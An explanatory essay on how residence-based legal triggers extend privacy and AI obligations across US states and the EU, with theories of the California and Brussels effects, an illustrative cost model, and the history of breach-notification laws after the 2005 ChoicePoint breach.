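# How residence-based triggers spread AI obligations across jurisdictions

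## What a residence-based trigger is and how a firm can respond

A residence-based trigger makes a law apply when the affected person lives in the jurisdiction, wherever the firm or its computers are. American states have used such triggers in laws on data breaches and consumer privacy, and lately on artificial intelligence (AI). A firm that serves customers across the country can therefore owe duties to some of them under the law of a state where it has no office. It must then decide whether to treat its other customers the same way, and that decision affects how far the state's rule reaches in practice.

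A lender with its only office in Ohio might score loan applications using an AI model on servers in Virginia. One applicant might live in Colorado but fill in the form while working in Illinois for a week. All four states have some connection to the decision, and whether each state's law applies depends on the kind of trigger its legislature wrote.

### The kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Fact that matters | State whose law applies to the loan |
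|---|---|---|
| Residence | Where the applicant lives | Colorado |
| Presence | Where the applicant is when she applies | Illinois |
| Location of the firm | Where the lender has its office | Ohio |
| Place of the transaction | Where a particular step takes place | Ohio if the step is the approval, Illinois if it is the signature, Colorado if it is the payment into her account |
| Business in the state above a size threshold | How large the lender is, or how much business it does there | Any state whose threshold the lender meets, usually subject to a further test such as residence |

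Virginia is missing from the last column because none of these triggers depends on where the computers are. Several laws can apply at once. If Ohio regulated lenders located there and Colorado protected its residents, the lender would have to obey both laws.

Three statutes show how legislatures word a residence trigger. California's breach-notification law, as published in Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022), requires "a person or business that conducts business in California" to notify "a resident of California" when an intruder may have taken that resident's data. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets a "consumer" see and delete the data that firms hold about them, and stop its sale. The statutory text on LegiScan defines a consumer as "a natural person who is a California resident". Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defines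 the same word as "an individual who is a Colorado resident".

The Colorado Act included lending in its "consequential decisions" and applied to any "person doing business in this state" that used a high-risk AI system to make them. Unless an exemption applied, the Ohio lender would have had to tell the applicant about the system before the decision and give her the principal reasons if it refused her. The Act would not have protected her if she had moved to Ohio a month earlier.

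The 2024 Act never came into force. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2026, *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*). The replacement defines "consumer" more broadly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reads the definition as including some people who live outside Colorado but seek an opportunity there.

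The CCPA adds a test of size. The California Privacy Protection Agency, in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, lists three thresholds for a for-profit firm that does business in the state, and meeting any one of them is enough:

- gross revenue of at least $26.625 million in the preceding year;
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more California residents or households;
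- earning at least half of annual revenue from selling or sharing Californians' personal information.

The revenue need not come from California. The National Law Review quotes the state's Attorney General as rejecting any such limit as inconsistent with the statute. A lender with $30 million in national revenue and two hundred Californian customers therefore falls under the CCPA, while one with $20 million in revenue and fifty thousand Californian customers does not, unless it makes half its money from their data. Other states combine revenue and consumer counts differently. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Utah's law covers a firm only if it has at least $25 million in revenue and processes the data of a minimum number of consumers. Both states use thresholds to determine which firms must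 comply, but whether the law protects a consumer still depends on residence.

The CCPA also contains an element of the place-of-transaction trigger. It exempts commercial conduct "wholly outside of California", though the text on LegiPlex sets demanding conditions for this exemption. The firm must have collected the information while the consumer was outside the state, no part of the sale of that information may occur in California, and the firm may not sell any information it collected while the consumer was there. A Nevada hotel that collects and sells data about a Californian guest entirely outside California could meet these conditions, even though the guest is still a California resident.

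### Residence and presence

Only California residents have rights under the CCPA, and they keep those rights when they are temporarily outside the state, as the California Attorney General explains in *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*. A tourist from Texas has no CCPA rights while visiting San Francisco.

The act takes its definition of "resident" from California's income tax rules (K&L Gates, 2018). Under those rules, a resident is anyone who is in California for "other than a temporary or transitory purpose", or who has a permanent home, or domicile, in California and is away for a temporary or transitory purpose (California Office of Tax Appeals, 2022). A person has only one domicile but may have several residences at the same time. Someone who divides the year between Sacramento and Denver could therefore count as a resident of both California and Colorado, and a firm could owe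 that person duties under both states' laws.

By contrast, Article 3(2) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the law firm Harneys reproduces, applies to firms without an establishment in the Union if they offer goods or services, paid or free, to people there or monitor behaviour that takes place there. People need not be citizens or residents to count as "in the EU", according to JD Supra's summary of guidance from the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data regulators.

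The firm must also direct its activity at people in the Union, so a person's presence there is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2019), another law firm, concluded from the board's final guidelines that collecting data about non-EU people on holiday in the EU probably does not trigger Article 3(2). The GDPR protects an American student who spends a term in Paris and joins a Californian music service that advertises in France, but probably not an American tourist who opens her hometown bank's app while visiting Paris.

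The two approaches overlap, but they also leave gaps. A Parisian on holiday in Los Angeles who orders from a local shop's website has no CCPA rights, because she lives in France. The GDPR's rule for foreign firms does not apply either, because she is outside the Union.

The GDPR also contains a firm-location trigger. An article on Mondaq explains that the law applies to data processing in the context of an establishment in the EU, even if the processing takes place elsewhere. A shop in Berlin must follow the GDPR for customers in Brazil as well as in Germany. The wide reach in that case comes from the law, not from a choice by the shop.

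### How a firm finds out where someone lives

Residence is a legal conclusion about a person's life, and a firm sees only signs of it. In a California tax appeal, the taxpayer has to prove the relevant facts, and the Office of Tax Appeals does not accept unsupported assertions. A firm running a website has to determine residence instantly, generally without documents. Naghmouchi, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Technical and Legal Frameworks of Various National Digital Identity*, note that the internet has never had built-in standards for identifying its users.

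For firms that have one, a billing address is the obvious starting point for working out where a customer lives. But it goes out of date when the customer moves, and it may be the address of a parent, an employer or a second home. Free services have no reason to collect billing addresses.

The firm can also easily ask people where they live, but they may give a false answer to gain a right or get around a block. Naghmouchi and colleagues distinguish details that users certify themselves from details that a trusted party, such as a public authority, has issued. Demanding documents would make the answer more reliable, though TrueVault, a vendor of privacy-compliance software, points out that not every resident has a state identity card. The firm would also have to collect more personal information to obey a privacy law.

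When a visitor has no account, the firm may have little information besides the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection to the sites it reaches. Firms match IP addresses to places and use the result for geofencing, which means changing or blocking a service according to a person's estimated location. But an IP address only shows where a connection appears to be, so it is a poor fit for a law about where somebody lives.

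Travellers are one problem with using location to determine residence. If the Ohio lender relied on IP addresses, it would mistake its Colorado applicant for an Illinois customer during the week of her trip, and a geofence around Colorado would miss her. A skier from Illinois who applied from a hotel in Aspen would fall inside the geofence without being a Colorado resident. Neither result would be an error under a presence-based law, which depends on where the person is at the time.

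The other is the user of a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a server somewhere else. A Coloradan at home in Denver can appear to be in Dallas, which misleads the firm under both kinds of law. Researchers use much the same technique. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) measured how websites treat visitors from ten countries by connecting through a server in each. They describe this as ensuring that the local privacy law applies. For California, it does not ensure this, because connecting through a Californian server makes a visitor appear to be in the state without making them a resident.

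Overlooking a resident is the more serious error because the firm may break the law, while sending a visitor an unnecessary notice does little harm. A cautious firm can set a wide geofence or combine several signs of residence. But if it uses the geofence to block people, a wide one turns away customers it could lawfully have served.

A firm should also treat displaying a right separately from honoring it. TrueVault's *Who Has Rights Under the CCPA?* (2024) advises that a firm may show or hide the CCPA's opt-out link according to IP address, but warns that it cannot limit the underlying rights this way. California's breach law uses IP addresses more carefully. The law firm Mintz explains that, in some cases, a firm may notify a resident online when the person connects from an IP address that the firm knows the resident customarily uses. A history of connections is better evidence than a single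 visit, but building one requires an account and some time.

How much this matters depends on the product. The Ohio lender can identify most Coloradans fairly easily because loan applicants give their home address, but the provider of a free chatbot that works without an account cannot.

### Four responses

Suppose the lender knows roughly which applicants live in Colorado, and Colorado requires it to notify them about its AI model. Under *uniform adoption*, it applies Colorado's rule to all applicants, so an applicant in Georgia also receives the notice. Under *differentiation*, it notifies only the Colorado applicants.

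*Exclusion* means that a firm stops offering a product, a feature or a job to people in the jurisdiction. The lender might stop lending to Coloradans, or it might withdraw only the AI feature by sending their applications to a human underwriter.

The remaining possibility is *non-compliance*, where the law applies but the firm does not follow it. Some firms may do this deliberately because they think enforcement is unlikely. Others may not know that an Ohio business can have duties under Colorado law.

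An outside observer can often tell these responses apart by comparing what people receive inside and outside the state. This is hardest when neither group receives what the rule requires, because the firm may be breaking the law or may fall outside it. The CCPA requires an opt-out link from businesses that sell or share personal information, so a missing link may mean only that the business does neither. A visible link also doesn't prove that opting out works. Tran and colleagues distinguished whether firms show the link outside California from whether non-Californians can complete an opt-out, either inside the state or elsewhere. They measured only the display of the link, because the rest was too difficult to observe.

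A firm can also respond differently to different parts of the same law. Colorado's 2024 Act would have required the lender to notify each affected consumer and complete a yearly impact assessment of its AI system. The lender could have sent the notices only to Coloradans, but an assessment of its single national model would have covered every applicant the model scores. A firm's choice of response depends largely on how much it costs to treat customers differently.

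### Two routes by which a rule spreads

A rule can reach people in other states because firms voluntarily extend it to them, or because other legislatures enact versions of it (legislative diffusion). For example, Tran and colleagues list states that adopted laws echoing California's privacy law, the CCPA: Colorado and Virginia in 2021, Connecticut and Utah in 2022, and seven more by September 2023.

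The difference matters to customers because a firm can withdraw protections it offers voluntarily. If a firm chooses to honour a deletion request from a New Yorker, it can change its policy next year, and the New Yorker has no right under the CCPA to object. A Coloradan with rights under Colorado's own privacy law does not depend on the firm's goodwill. Voluntary and required protections can look identical on a screen. A shop that showed Coloradans an opt-out link in 2022 was going beyond its legal duties, but after the Colorado Privacy Act took effect on July 1, 2023, it might have shown the same link to comply with that law.

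Tran and colleagues dealt with this problem by observing websites from five states, including Illinois because it had no comparable law during their study. They also looked separately at firms that offer the link to Californians even though the CCPA probably does not bind them. In that case the rule has spread to more firms, but the people who benefit still live in California.

A firm that shows the link to someone in Illinois may have decided to give everybody the same choice. It may also want to reach Californians who are away from home, since the CCPA still protects them and an IP address cannot identify them as Californians. Showing the link everywhere is the simplest way to be sure of reaching them.

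## When it pays to apply one state's rule everywhere

The usual explanation for uniform adoption is cost. A firm that must follow a strict rule for some customers may find it cheaper to follow the rule for everyone than to run two versions of its business. Scholars developed this idea for cars, chemicals and food before anyone applied it to AI, and they have used the same names for several different mechanisms.

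### The California effect

David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, coined the term "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up* for the tendency of regulation to move towards the standards of stricter jurisdictions. His leading example, car exhaust limits, is a case of legislative diffusion. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* quotes Vogel's account. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1970 let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country. Congress raised the national limits to California's level in 1990, and in 1994 twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's newer limits.

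Perkins and Neumayer (2010) explain in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* that firms can help spread a strict foreign rule to their home market. A carmaker that has redesigned its cars for a strict export market has two reasons to want the same rule at home. It could build one model for both markets, and competitors that sell only at home would have to pay for technology it already has. German carmakers, which sold many cars in America, supported stricter emission limits in Europe for these reasons.

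Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), reads Vogel's book as a theory of this kind of lobbying, not as a claim that California's limits changed the cars sold in states without similar rules. But Vogel has also given a simpler explanation. In the radio report *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (Ma and Woods, 2022), he said that a firm that does not want to make separate products for California and the rest of the country might as well make them all to California's standards. So the term "California effect" covers both legislative diffusion and uniform adoption, even as explained by Vogel, who coined it.

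Tests of the legislative version have given mixed results. Perkins and Neumayer found that developing countries that export cars and parts to places with stricter emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (2002), Fredriksson and Millimet tested whether California led other American states in how much their pollution rules cost between 1977 and 1994, and found "at best a minor role". The theory is less likely to hold for pollution control in general than for car exhaust, because a factory in Ohio can usually sell its goods in California without meeting California's rules for factories. Neither study measured whether firms extend a rule to customers whom no law covers.

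### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, applied the idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). She distinguishes a *de facto* effect, in which firms follow EU rules worldwide, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt them. The first is uniform adoption and the second is legislative diffusion. In a shorter version of the article, *Exporting Standards* (2014), she sets out five conditions for a jurisdiction to spread its rules through the market alone:

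- a large market, compared with the other places where the firm could sell;
- regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write rules and the power to punish firms that break them;
- a preference for strict rules;
- inelastic targets, meaning that whatever the rule regulates cannot easily move away;
- non-divisibility, meaning that the firm cannot lawfully, technically or profitably keep different standards in different markets.

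The first four conditions explain why a firm complies inside the jurisdiction. American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals had little effect on them, while Japanese and Korean carmakers with many European customers adapted. A residence-based trigger satisfies the fourth condition almost automatically, because few people move house to escape a consumer law, whereas capital can leave a country that taxes it heavily. The firm also gains nothing by moving its own office or servers.

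Only the fifth condition, non-divisibility, determines whether the firm treats everyone alike. Bradford's example of legal non-divisibility is General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which could not go ahead in America alone after the EU blocked it. Her main example of technical non-divisibility is Google, which she says could not isolate its European data collection and so adjusted its global operations. She adds that new technology may remove such obstacles. Economic non-divisibility depends on the savings from a single production process. For example, some American farmers grow only EU-approved genetically modified crops, because keeping two harvests apart takes separate fields, equipment, storage and shipping containers.

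Where a firm can divide its conduct cheaply, Bradford expects it to comply only in the jurisdiction that imposes the rule. Employers do not pay all their workers the highest minimum wage that applies to any of them, and film distributors used DVD region codes to keep prices and release dates separate. A duty that depends on residence is usually legally divisible, because the statute separates the people it covers from everyone else. Its spread then depends on technical and economic obstacles to treating the two groups differently.

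### The cost-based version

Frankenreiter isolates the part of the theory that rests on those obstacles. In a cost-based California effect, a firm follows the strictest standard it faces anywhere, even where the law does not require it, because of the expense of treating customers differently. He notes that his definition largely overlaps with Bradford's conditions, but he excludes firms that extend a rule because customers want it.

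He illustrates it with an imaginary company, Widget Inc., the only maker of widgets in neighbouring Columbiana and East Atlantica. It makes them from a plastic that some people consider a health hazard. Steel widgets are harmless, but they cost more and have no other advantage. East Atlantica passes a law requiring steel widgets. Columbiana has no such law, and its consumers will not pay extra for steel.

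The company's most obvious response is to sell steel widgets in East Atlantica and plastic ones in Columbiana. If steel is too expensive, it may leave East Atlantica. It will sell steel widgets in both places only if making both kinds is costly enough, for instance because it would need a second factory. In that case, people in Columbiana get a product they did not want and may pay more for it, while East Atlantica's consumers benefit from the savings of a single production line. The rule may also be a harmful one. Frankenreiter points out in ProMarket that the same cost pressure could lead a firm to apply one country's censorship to users elsewhere.

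If steel widgets are legal in two states, one product can satisfy both states' laws. Frankenreiter calls rules *nested* when obeying one means obeying the other. Suppose one state requires a lender to tell applicants about its AI model, and another requires the same notice plus the reasons for a refusal. A lender that follows the second rule everywhere also satisfies the first.

Two states' rules can also differ so that complying with one doesn't satisfy the other. If one state requires notice and another requires human review, the strictest standard is to do both. Bradford likewise notes that firms that cannot separate their markets may end up following a combination of rules stricter than any single regulator required. In the extreme case, a firm cannot comply with both rules at once, as when one state orders it to keep a record for three years and another orders it to delete the record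 after one. Michael Knoll and Ruth Mason call this the "Balkans Effect", as Frankenreiter notes. The firm then has to follow different rules in each state or leave one of the markets.

Frankenreiter doubts that the cost-based effect is common online. Services can estimate where their users are, and most of the American services he studied gave Europeans stronger privacy protection than they gave Americans. He acknowledges that physical goods may be harder to customise than digital ones, and that sorting people by state may be harder than sorting them by country.

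### Applying the theory to AI

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) asked which parts of the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act would spread through the market. In their account, a firm first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it compares the profit from selling its compliant product elsewhere with the profit from selling a non-compliant one there. The compliant product may attract more or fewer customers, and its variable compliance costs grow with the number of customers. To sell the non-compliant product, the firm must maintain a second production process and work out which customers should get which version. The fixed cost of meeting the EU rule does not affect this second decision, because the firm has already paid it to stay.

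The cost of a second version depends on when in development it has to split from the first, a split Siegmann and Anderljung call forking. If a rule affects the data used to train a model, the fork comes early and the firm may have to train two models. If the rule only requires a chatbot to identify itself, the firm can add a line of text for some users without changing the system. Tesla forked late to meet European limits on driver assistance, using a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions there. Some duties, such as human oversight, also need staff in proportion to users, so they remain expensive to extend even after the firm has built the system.

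The two authors add conditions that Bradford's list leaves out. The firms must operate in several jurisdictions, and an industry of a few large firms can more easily settle on one policy that puts none of them at a disadvantage. A firm that already sells different versions in different places is also less likely to merge them. They therefore thought a market effect was likely for medical devices and unlikely for credit scoring, which mostly happens within national or regional markets. That reason is weaker between American states, where a single lender may score applicants from Georgia and Colorado with the same model.

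Josephson applied Bradford's conditions to three kinds of AI rule that California might adopt. He put the chance of a *de facto* effect at about 80% for rules on models trained on Californians' personal data, because developers cannot tell which data came from Californians. He estimated about 20% for rules based on the amount of computing used in training, because a developer could save a copy of the model before it reached the threshold, offer that copy in California, and sell the fully trained model elsewhere without the required safety features. For rules resembling the EU's draft Act, he again estimated about 80%. He based these figures on his own judgement rather than on data about how firms behaved.

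### A model with invented numbers

A small model shows how these costs interact. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

An online service has N = 10 million users, and a share s of them live in states that impose a duty. Over the firm's planning period, each user earns it m = $5, and the duty costs c = $0.20 per user to whom the firm applies it. Telling residents apart and running two versions costs F = $1.6 million. Uniform adoption costs cN, differentiation costs F + csN, and exclusion costs msN in lost earnings.

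| Share of users in regulated states | Uniform adoption | Differentiation | Exclusion | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $2.00 million | $1.66 million | $1.50 million | Exclusion |
| 12% | $2.00 million | $1.84 million | $6.00 million | Differentiation |
| 40% | $2.00 million | $2.40 million | $20.00 million | Uniform adoption |

Differentiation costs less than uniform adoption when F + csN < cN, or F < cN(1 − s). The right-hand side is what the firm saves by not applying the duty to people outside the regulated states. Here that saving falls below $1.6 million once the share passes 20%. Uniform adoption costs less than exclusion when cN < msN, or s > c/m. With these numbers the threshold is 0.20/5, or 4%, whatever the firm's size.

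At a 3% share, even differentiation costs more than excluding the state's residents. It becomes cheaper than exclusion at a share of F/((m − c)N), about 3.3%. The firm therefore excludes residents below 3.3%, differentiates between 3.3% and 20%, and applies the state's rule to everyone above 20%. If sorting cost more than $1.92 million, differentiation would never be the cheapest option, and the firm would switch directly from exclusion to uniform adoption at 4%.

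The model assumes that a firm can turn a state's residents away without spending anything, perhaps by removing the state from the list on its sign-up page. If blocking them took the same careful sorting as differentiation, exclusion would cost F + msN and would never be cheaper than differentiation as long as the firm earned more from a user than it spent on meeting the duty for that user.

California alone comes close to the middle row of the table, since Ma and Woods report that Californians accounted for about an eighth of US consumer spending in 2020. On these numbers, California's rule would not spread by itself, but it would if enough other states copied it to push their combined share past 20%. People in the remaining states would then receive the protection too.

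### Fixed costs and the size of the firm

Many duties also carry a one-off cost K, such as the cost of redesigning a system or writing its documentation. Uniform adoption then costs K + cN, and differentiation costs K + F + csN. K appears in both, so it does not affect the choice between them. But it makes exclusion more attractive, because a firm that leaves avoids K.

K matters most when *c* is close to zero, as with a safety test that a developer runs once on a model everybody uses. Differentiation then costs K + F and uniform adoption costs K, so differentiating saves nothing. The firm either complies for all its users or leaves the state, and it stays if K is less than msN. Suppose K is $3 million. If the state's share is 3%, the firm leaves, because leaving gives up $1.5 million. If the share is 12%, leaving would give up $6 million, so the firm complies for everyone.

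Fixed costs also help explain two predictions about firm size that seem to conflict. Frankenreiter expects smaller firms to adopt a strict rule everywhere more often than large ones, provided they stay in the market. Siegmann and Anderljung expect large firms to spread the rule, because they are more willing to pay the fixed costs of staying. In the model, a firm with one million users, 12% of them regulated, would pay $200,000 to adopt the rule everywhere and $1.62 million to differentiate, so it has no reason to sort its users. A firm with 100 million users would pay $20 million to adopt the rule everywhere and $4 million to differentiate, so it differentiates. But if K, the fixed cost of staying, is $3 million, the small firm leaves, because it earns only $600,000 from its regulated users.

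### Penalties and errors

The first table leaves out non-compliance. If the firm expects a penalty of *q* per covered user, after allowing for the chance that it isn't caught, breaking the law costs qsN. At a share of 12%, the cheapest lawful response costs $1.84 million for 1.2 million residents, or about $1.53 each. If *q* is below that, a firm that looks only at cost will ignore the rule and won't extend it to other states. This is why Bradford includes regulatory capacity among her conditions.

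Penalties also affect firms that try to comply. Suppose the firm differentiates but overlooks 2% of the 1.2 million residents, and expects a penalty of $10 for each. Those 24,000 mistakes add $240,000 to the cost of differentiation. Differentiation had been $160,000 cheaper than uniform adoption, so applying the duty to everyone is now cheaper by $80,000.

The firm could also apply the duty to more users. If catching nearly all the residents meant applying it to 5% of the 8.8 million other users by mistake, the extra cost would be $88,000, and differentiation would remain the cheapest response. Penalties for missed residents therefore favour uniform adoption most where catching nearly all of them costs more. Siegmann and Anderljung expected identification to be inexpensive under the EU's Act because they assumed that a good-faith check, such as one based on IP addresses, would be enough,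 but a law that protects residents wherever they are may require more.

Josephson's example of California's Proposition 65 suggests that companies may apply one state's rule everywhere when it is especially hard to sort goods by destination. The law requires warnings about certain harmful chemicals, and a missing warning can cost up to $2,500 a day. To label only the goods that will reach California, a manufacturer would have to predict which ones those are. Labels cost little, so shoppers far from California see the warnings too.

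### Conflicting rules

The share *s* can include users from several states only if one version of the duty satisfies all of those states. If two states, each with 12% of the firm's users, impose the same duty, *s* is 24%. Uniform adoption then costs $2.0 million and differentiation costs $2.08 million, so the firm applies the duty to all its users.

If the two states instead impose different duties that each cost $0.20 per user, applying both to everyone costs $4.0 million. Differentiation still costs $2.08 million if sorting users for the second state adds nothing to F. The same number of people live under regulation either way, but the firm extends protection to everyone else only when the two states' duties match. A legislature that adopts another state's rule with changes, even ones that strengthen it, can therefore make uniform adoption less likely.

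### Reputation and customer demand

A firm may extend a rule even when sorting its users costs nothing. If people outside the regulated states value the protection at more than $0.20 each, and the firm can earn that much from them, it gains by offering the protection to everyone. Frankenreiter calls this voluntary compliance and distinguishes it from the cost-based effect. Voluntary compliance leaves the additional customers better off on the whole. The firm can also withdraw the protection more easily than in the cost-based case, because it doesn't have to build a second version first.

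Even with demand of this kind, a firm may not offer the protection until a law requires it. Frankenreiter suggests that a law can draw people's attention to a problem, or help them recognise a good product when they can't judge quality themselves. A law can also force the firm to pay a fixed cost that it would not have paid by choice. Suppose the protection earns an extra $0.25 from every user. Without a law, offering it to all 10 million users would bring in $500,000 after running costs, too little to justify a fixed cost K of $3 million. Once the firm has paid K for its regulated users, extending the protection to the other 8.8 million earns another $440,000.

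Reputation can have a similar effect. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of Nestlé, which critics attacked for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. They think AI companies are especially exposed to complaints from the press and their own staff about double standards. In the model at 12%, any loss of goodwill worth more than $160,000 would lead the firm to treat everyone alike.

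Customers may also dislike what a rule requires. Siegmann and Anderljung note that a chatbot may be less effective at customer service if it announces itself as a machine. If this duty reduced the firm's earnings from each unregulated user by $0.10, uniform adoption at a share of 40% would cost $2.6 million instead of $2.0 million. Differentiation would again be cheaper, at $2.4 million.

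## How breach-notification laws spread from California to every state

Breach notices are a useful test of the cost theory because a firm can sort them by state for almost nothing. It needs an address to send a letter, and the address usually shows where the person lives. A firm that considered only cost would therefore notify only the residents the law covers. In the best-known case, ChoicePoint began by notifying only Californians in February 2005, but within days it decided to notify people in other states too.

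### California's law

In April 2002, intruders broke into a state computer system holding payroll records for about 265,000 California government employees, who did not learn of it for weeks. The legislature passed Senate Bill 1386 later that year, and it took effect on July 1, 2003. *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting* (Bingisser, 2008) describes the law as the first to require notifying victims of security breaches.

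The law covers a person's name combined with certain other details, such as a Social Security number, a driver's licence number or the information needed to access a financial account. If an outsider acquires this data unencrypted, the firm must notify the people affected "in the most expedient time possible", although the police can ask it to wait. The firm must notify them even if harm is unlikely. If notices would cost more than $250,000 or go to more than 500,000 people, the firm may use email, its website and statewide media instead of individual letters.

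Before California's breach-notification law took effect in 2003, firms had little reason to disclose a breach. In April 2005, LexisNexis and ChoicePoint, two of the largest data brokers (firms that compile and sell personal information), admitted to a Senate committee that they had not told consumers about breaches that occurred before the law. InternetNews' *Data Brokers Step Into Senate Panel's Fire*, which covered the hearing, counted at least 12 disclosed breaches since the law took effect, exposing more than 10 million people.

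### ChoicePoint's two rounds of letters

ChoicePoint, based in Georgia, sold background information on nearly every American adult to insurers, employers and government agencies. Thieves used stolen identities to pose as debt collectors and check-cashing companies. *The ChoicePoint Dilemma*, by Otto, Antón and Baumer, reports that they opened 50 accounts and ran around 17,000 searches. An employee became suspicious in September 2004. ChoicePoint's chief executive, Derek Smith, later told a U.S. House hearing that the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department had asked the company to delay its notices while the department investigated.

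In early February 2005, ChoicePoint wrote to about 35,000 Californians, and the press had the story by February 14. The next day, a spokesman said there was no evidence that the problem had spread beyond California (Associated Press, *Calls for federal regulation grow as Choicepoint scandal widens*, 2005). On February 16, the company announced letters to another 110,000 people around the country. On February 21, it gave exact figures of 144,778 people, including 34,114 in California (Associated Press, *ChoicePoint updates identity theft investigation*, 2005). There were possible victims in every state. Otto and colleagues put the number notified by the end of 2005 at roughly 163,000.

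Accounts of the case give different numbers of state attorneys general who pressed the company to write to everyone because the count rose during the campaign. Illinois's attorney general announced a letter on February 16, and her press release, quoted by beSpacific, names 18 co-signers, for a total of 19. Three days later, the Associated Press updated its story *Calls for federal regulation grow with data retailer scandal* and raised the count to 38. A third figure, 44, comes from the Arizona Attorney General's announcement of a 2007 settlement between ChoicePoint and attorneys general.

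Sources differ on which group of attorneys general persuaded ChoicePoint to send the extra notices. Bingisser writes that the company gave in after 38 of them wrote to it, but it announced the notices when the group numbered only 19. Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* credits the group of 19. That is possible, but their letter became public on the same day as ChoicePoint's announcement, and it is unclear which came first.

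ChoicePoint gave a different reason, saying it had expanded the warnings after learning from the sheriff's investigators that the fraud ring appeared to be national, according to the Associated Press' *ChoicePoint Struck by ID Theft Crime Ring* (2005). This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because Smith told the House that the company had finished reconstructing the thieves' searches before it began sending letters. If so, it could already have seen that three-quarters of the people in those searches lived outside California. Smith also said that ChoicePoint had "voluntarily elected to use the California law" as its basis for notifying people in all states.

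Public pressure is the more likely reason ChoicePoint sent the 110,000 extra letters, and the money at stake was enough to justify sending them. On the day of the announcement, a New York legislator asked his state to suspend an $800,000 contract with ChoicePoint until the company agreed to warn New Yorkers. At an illustrative $2 each, the extra letters would have cost $220,000. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California was also calling for hearings on a national notification law. Otto and colleagues report that the breach cost the company at least $19.3 million in 2005 for legal fees, notices and audits.

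State governments could put this pressure on ChoicePoint because they bought its services and could pass laws against it. Consumers could not punish the company by shopping elsewhere. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Gray (2005), in *ChoicePoint Data Theft Fallout Spreads to 145,000*, that the people whose data was stolen were not ChoicePoint's customers, and that treating them badly would invite Congress to regulate.

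### If nobody had noticed

Without the publicity, ChoicePoint would probably have sent only 35,000 letters. It had told nobody about its earlier breaches. When senators pressed its president, Curling (2005), about that silence, he offered no explanation, although his prepared testimony said that the company had "built upon" California's law. Otto and colleagues note that an executive also conceded to Congress that consumers might never have heard of the 2005 breach without the law.

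The start date of California's law affected who received ChoicePoint's letters even in other states, where the law didn't apply and the letters were voluntary. ChoicePoint at first searched only for fraud committed since that date, and Bingisser points out that people whose data the thieves had obtained earlier received no letter.

A few weeks later, LexisNexis sent notices to people outside California as well. It discovered a breach at a subsidiary in February 2005 and wrote to about 30,000 people in March. It then reviewed searches back to January 2003, six months before California's law took effect, and found about 280,000 more people who might have been affected. Kurt Sanford, its chief executive for corporate and federal markets, told a U.S. Senate hearing that the company was offering all of them credit monitoring. Congress was investigating the industry at the time, so these decisions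 are weak evidence of what LexisNexis would have done without that scrutiny.

The publicity depended on California's law, because the story came out after Californians received their letters. ChoicePoint could limit its letters to Californians, but the news still spread to other states. A firm that notifies only the residents a law covers therefore reveals to people elsewhere that they may not have been told about a breach that affects them. This effect is particular to disclosure rules, and would not occur with a duty that a firm could perform for residents without outsiders finding out.

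Cases that newspapers never reported are much harder to judge. If a company quietly notified only Californians in 2004, an outsider could easily conclude that all its victims lived in California.

### From one statute to fifty

Voluntary letters protected people affected by one breach but gave a resident of Ohio no right to hear about the next one. State legislatures began to create that right almost at once.

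On February 17, 2005, Consumers Union counted two states besides California that were considering notification bills, in the headline of *11 States Consider Security Freeze Right For Consumers* (2005). By April there were 26, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. Arkansas was the first to follow California, passing its law in March. The National Conference of State Legislatures, an association of state lawmakers, counted 22 states that enacted laws in 2005, according to Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015).

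| Period | States passing their first law | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | California | 1 |
| 2005 | 22 states | 23 |
| 2006–2008 | 21 states | 44 |
| 2009–2010 | Missouri, Mississippi | 46 |
| 2014 | Kentucky | 47 |
| 2017 | New Mexico | 48 |
| 2018 | Alabama, South Dakota | 50 |

The later rows draw on the state-by-state list in Hamilton (2025), with the date for Colorado corrected. Hamilton counts 43 states by 2008 and seven afterwards, apparently because the list dates Colorado's law to a 2018 bill, but Bingisser had already included a Colorado statute a decade earlier. Bingisser's figure of 36 states by October 2006 is probably slightly too high, since the supporting list includes laws that Maryland and Oregon passed in 2007.

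The files of the Alaska State Legislature (2005) show that Les Gara and John Coghill, the sponsors of House Bill 226, used the ChoicePoint case to argue for the bill. They told colleagues that ChoicePoint had known of the breach since the previous fall but had not told 251 Alaskans until February. A consumer group's letter of support also cited the figure of 251. The sponsors said they had modelled the notification rules on California's.

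The 251 Alaskans had received letters by then. Their number was available because ChoicePoint had notified people nationwide and announced a breakdown by state. In this case, notifying people nationwide helped breach-notification laws spread by giving legislators local victims to cite. The sponsors still thought a state law was necessary because they objected that the company had been free to decide when, and whether, to tell Alaskans.

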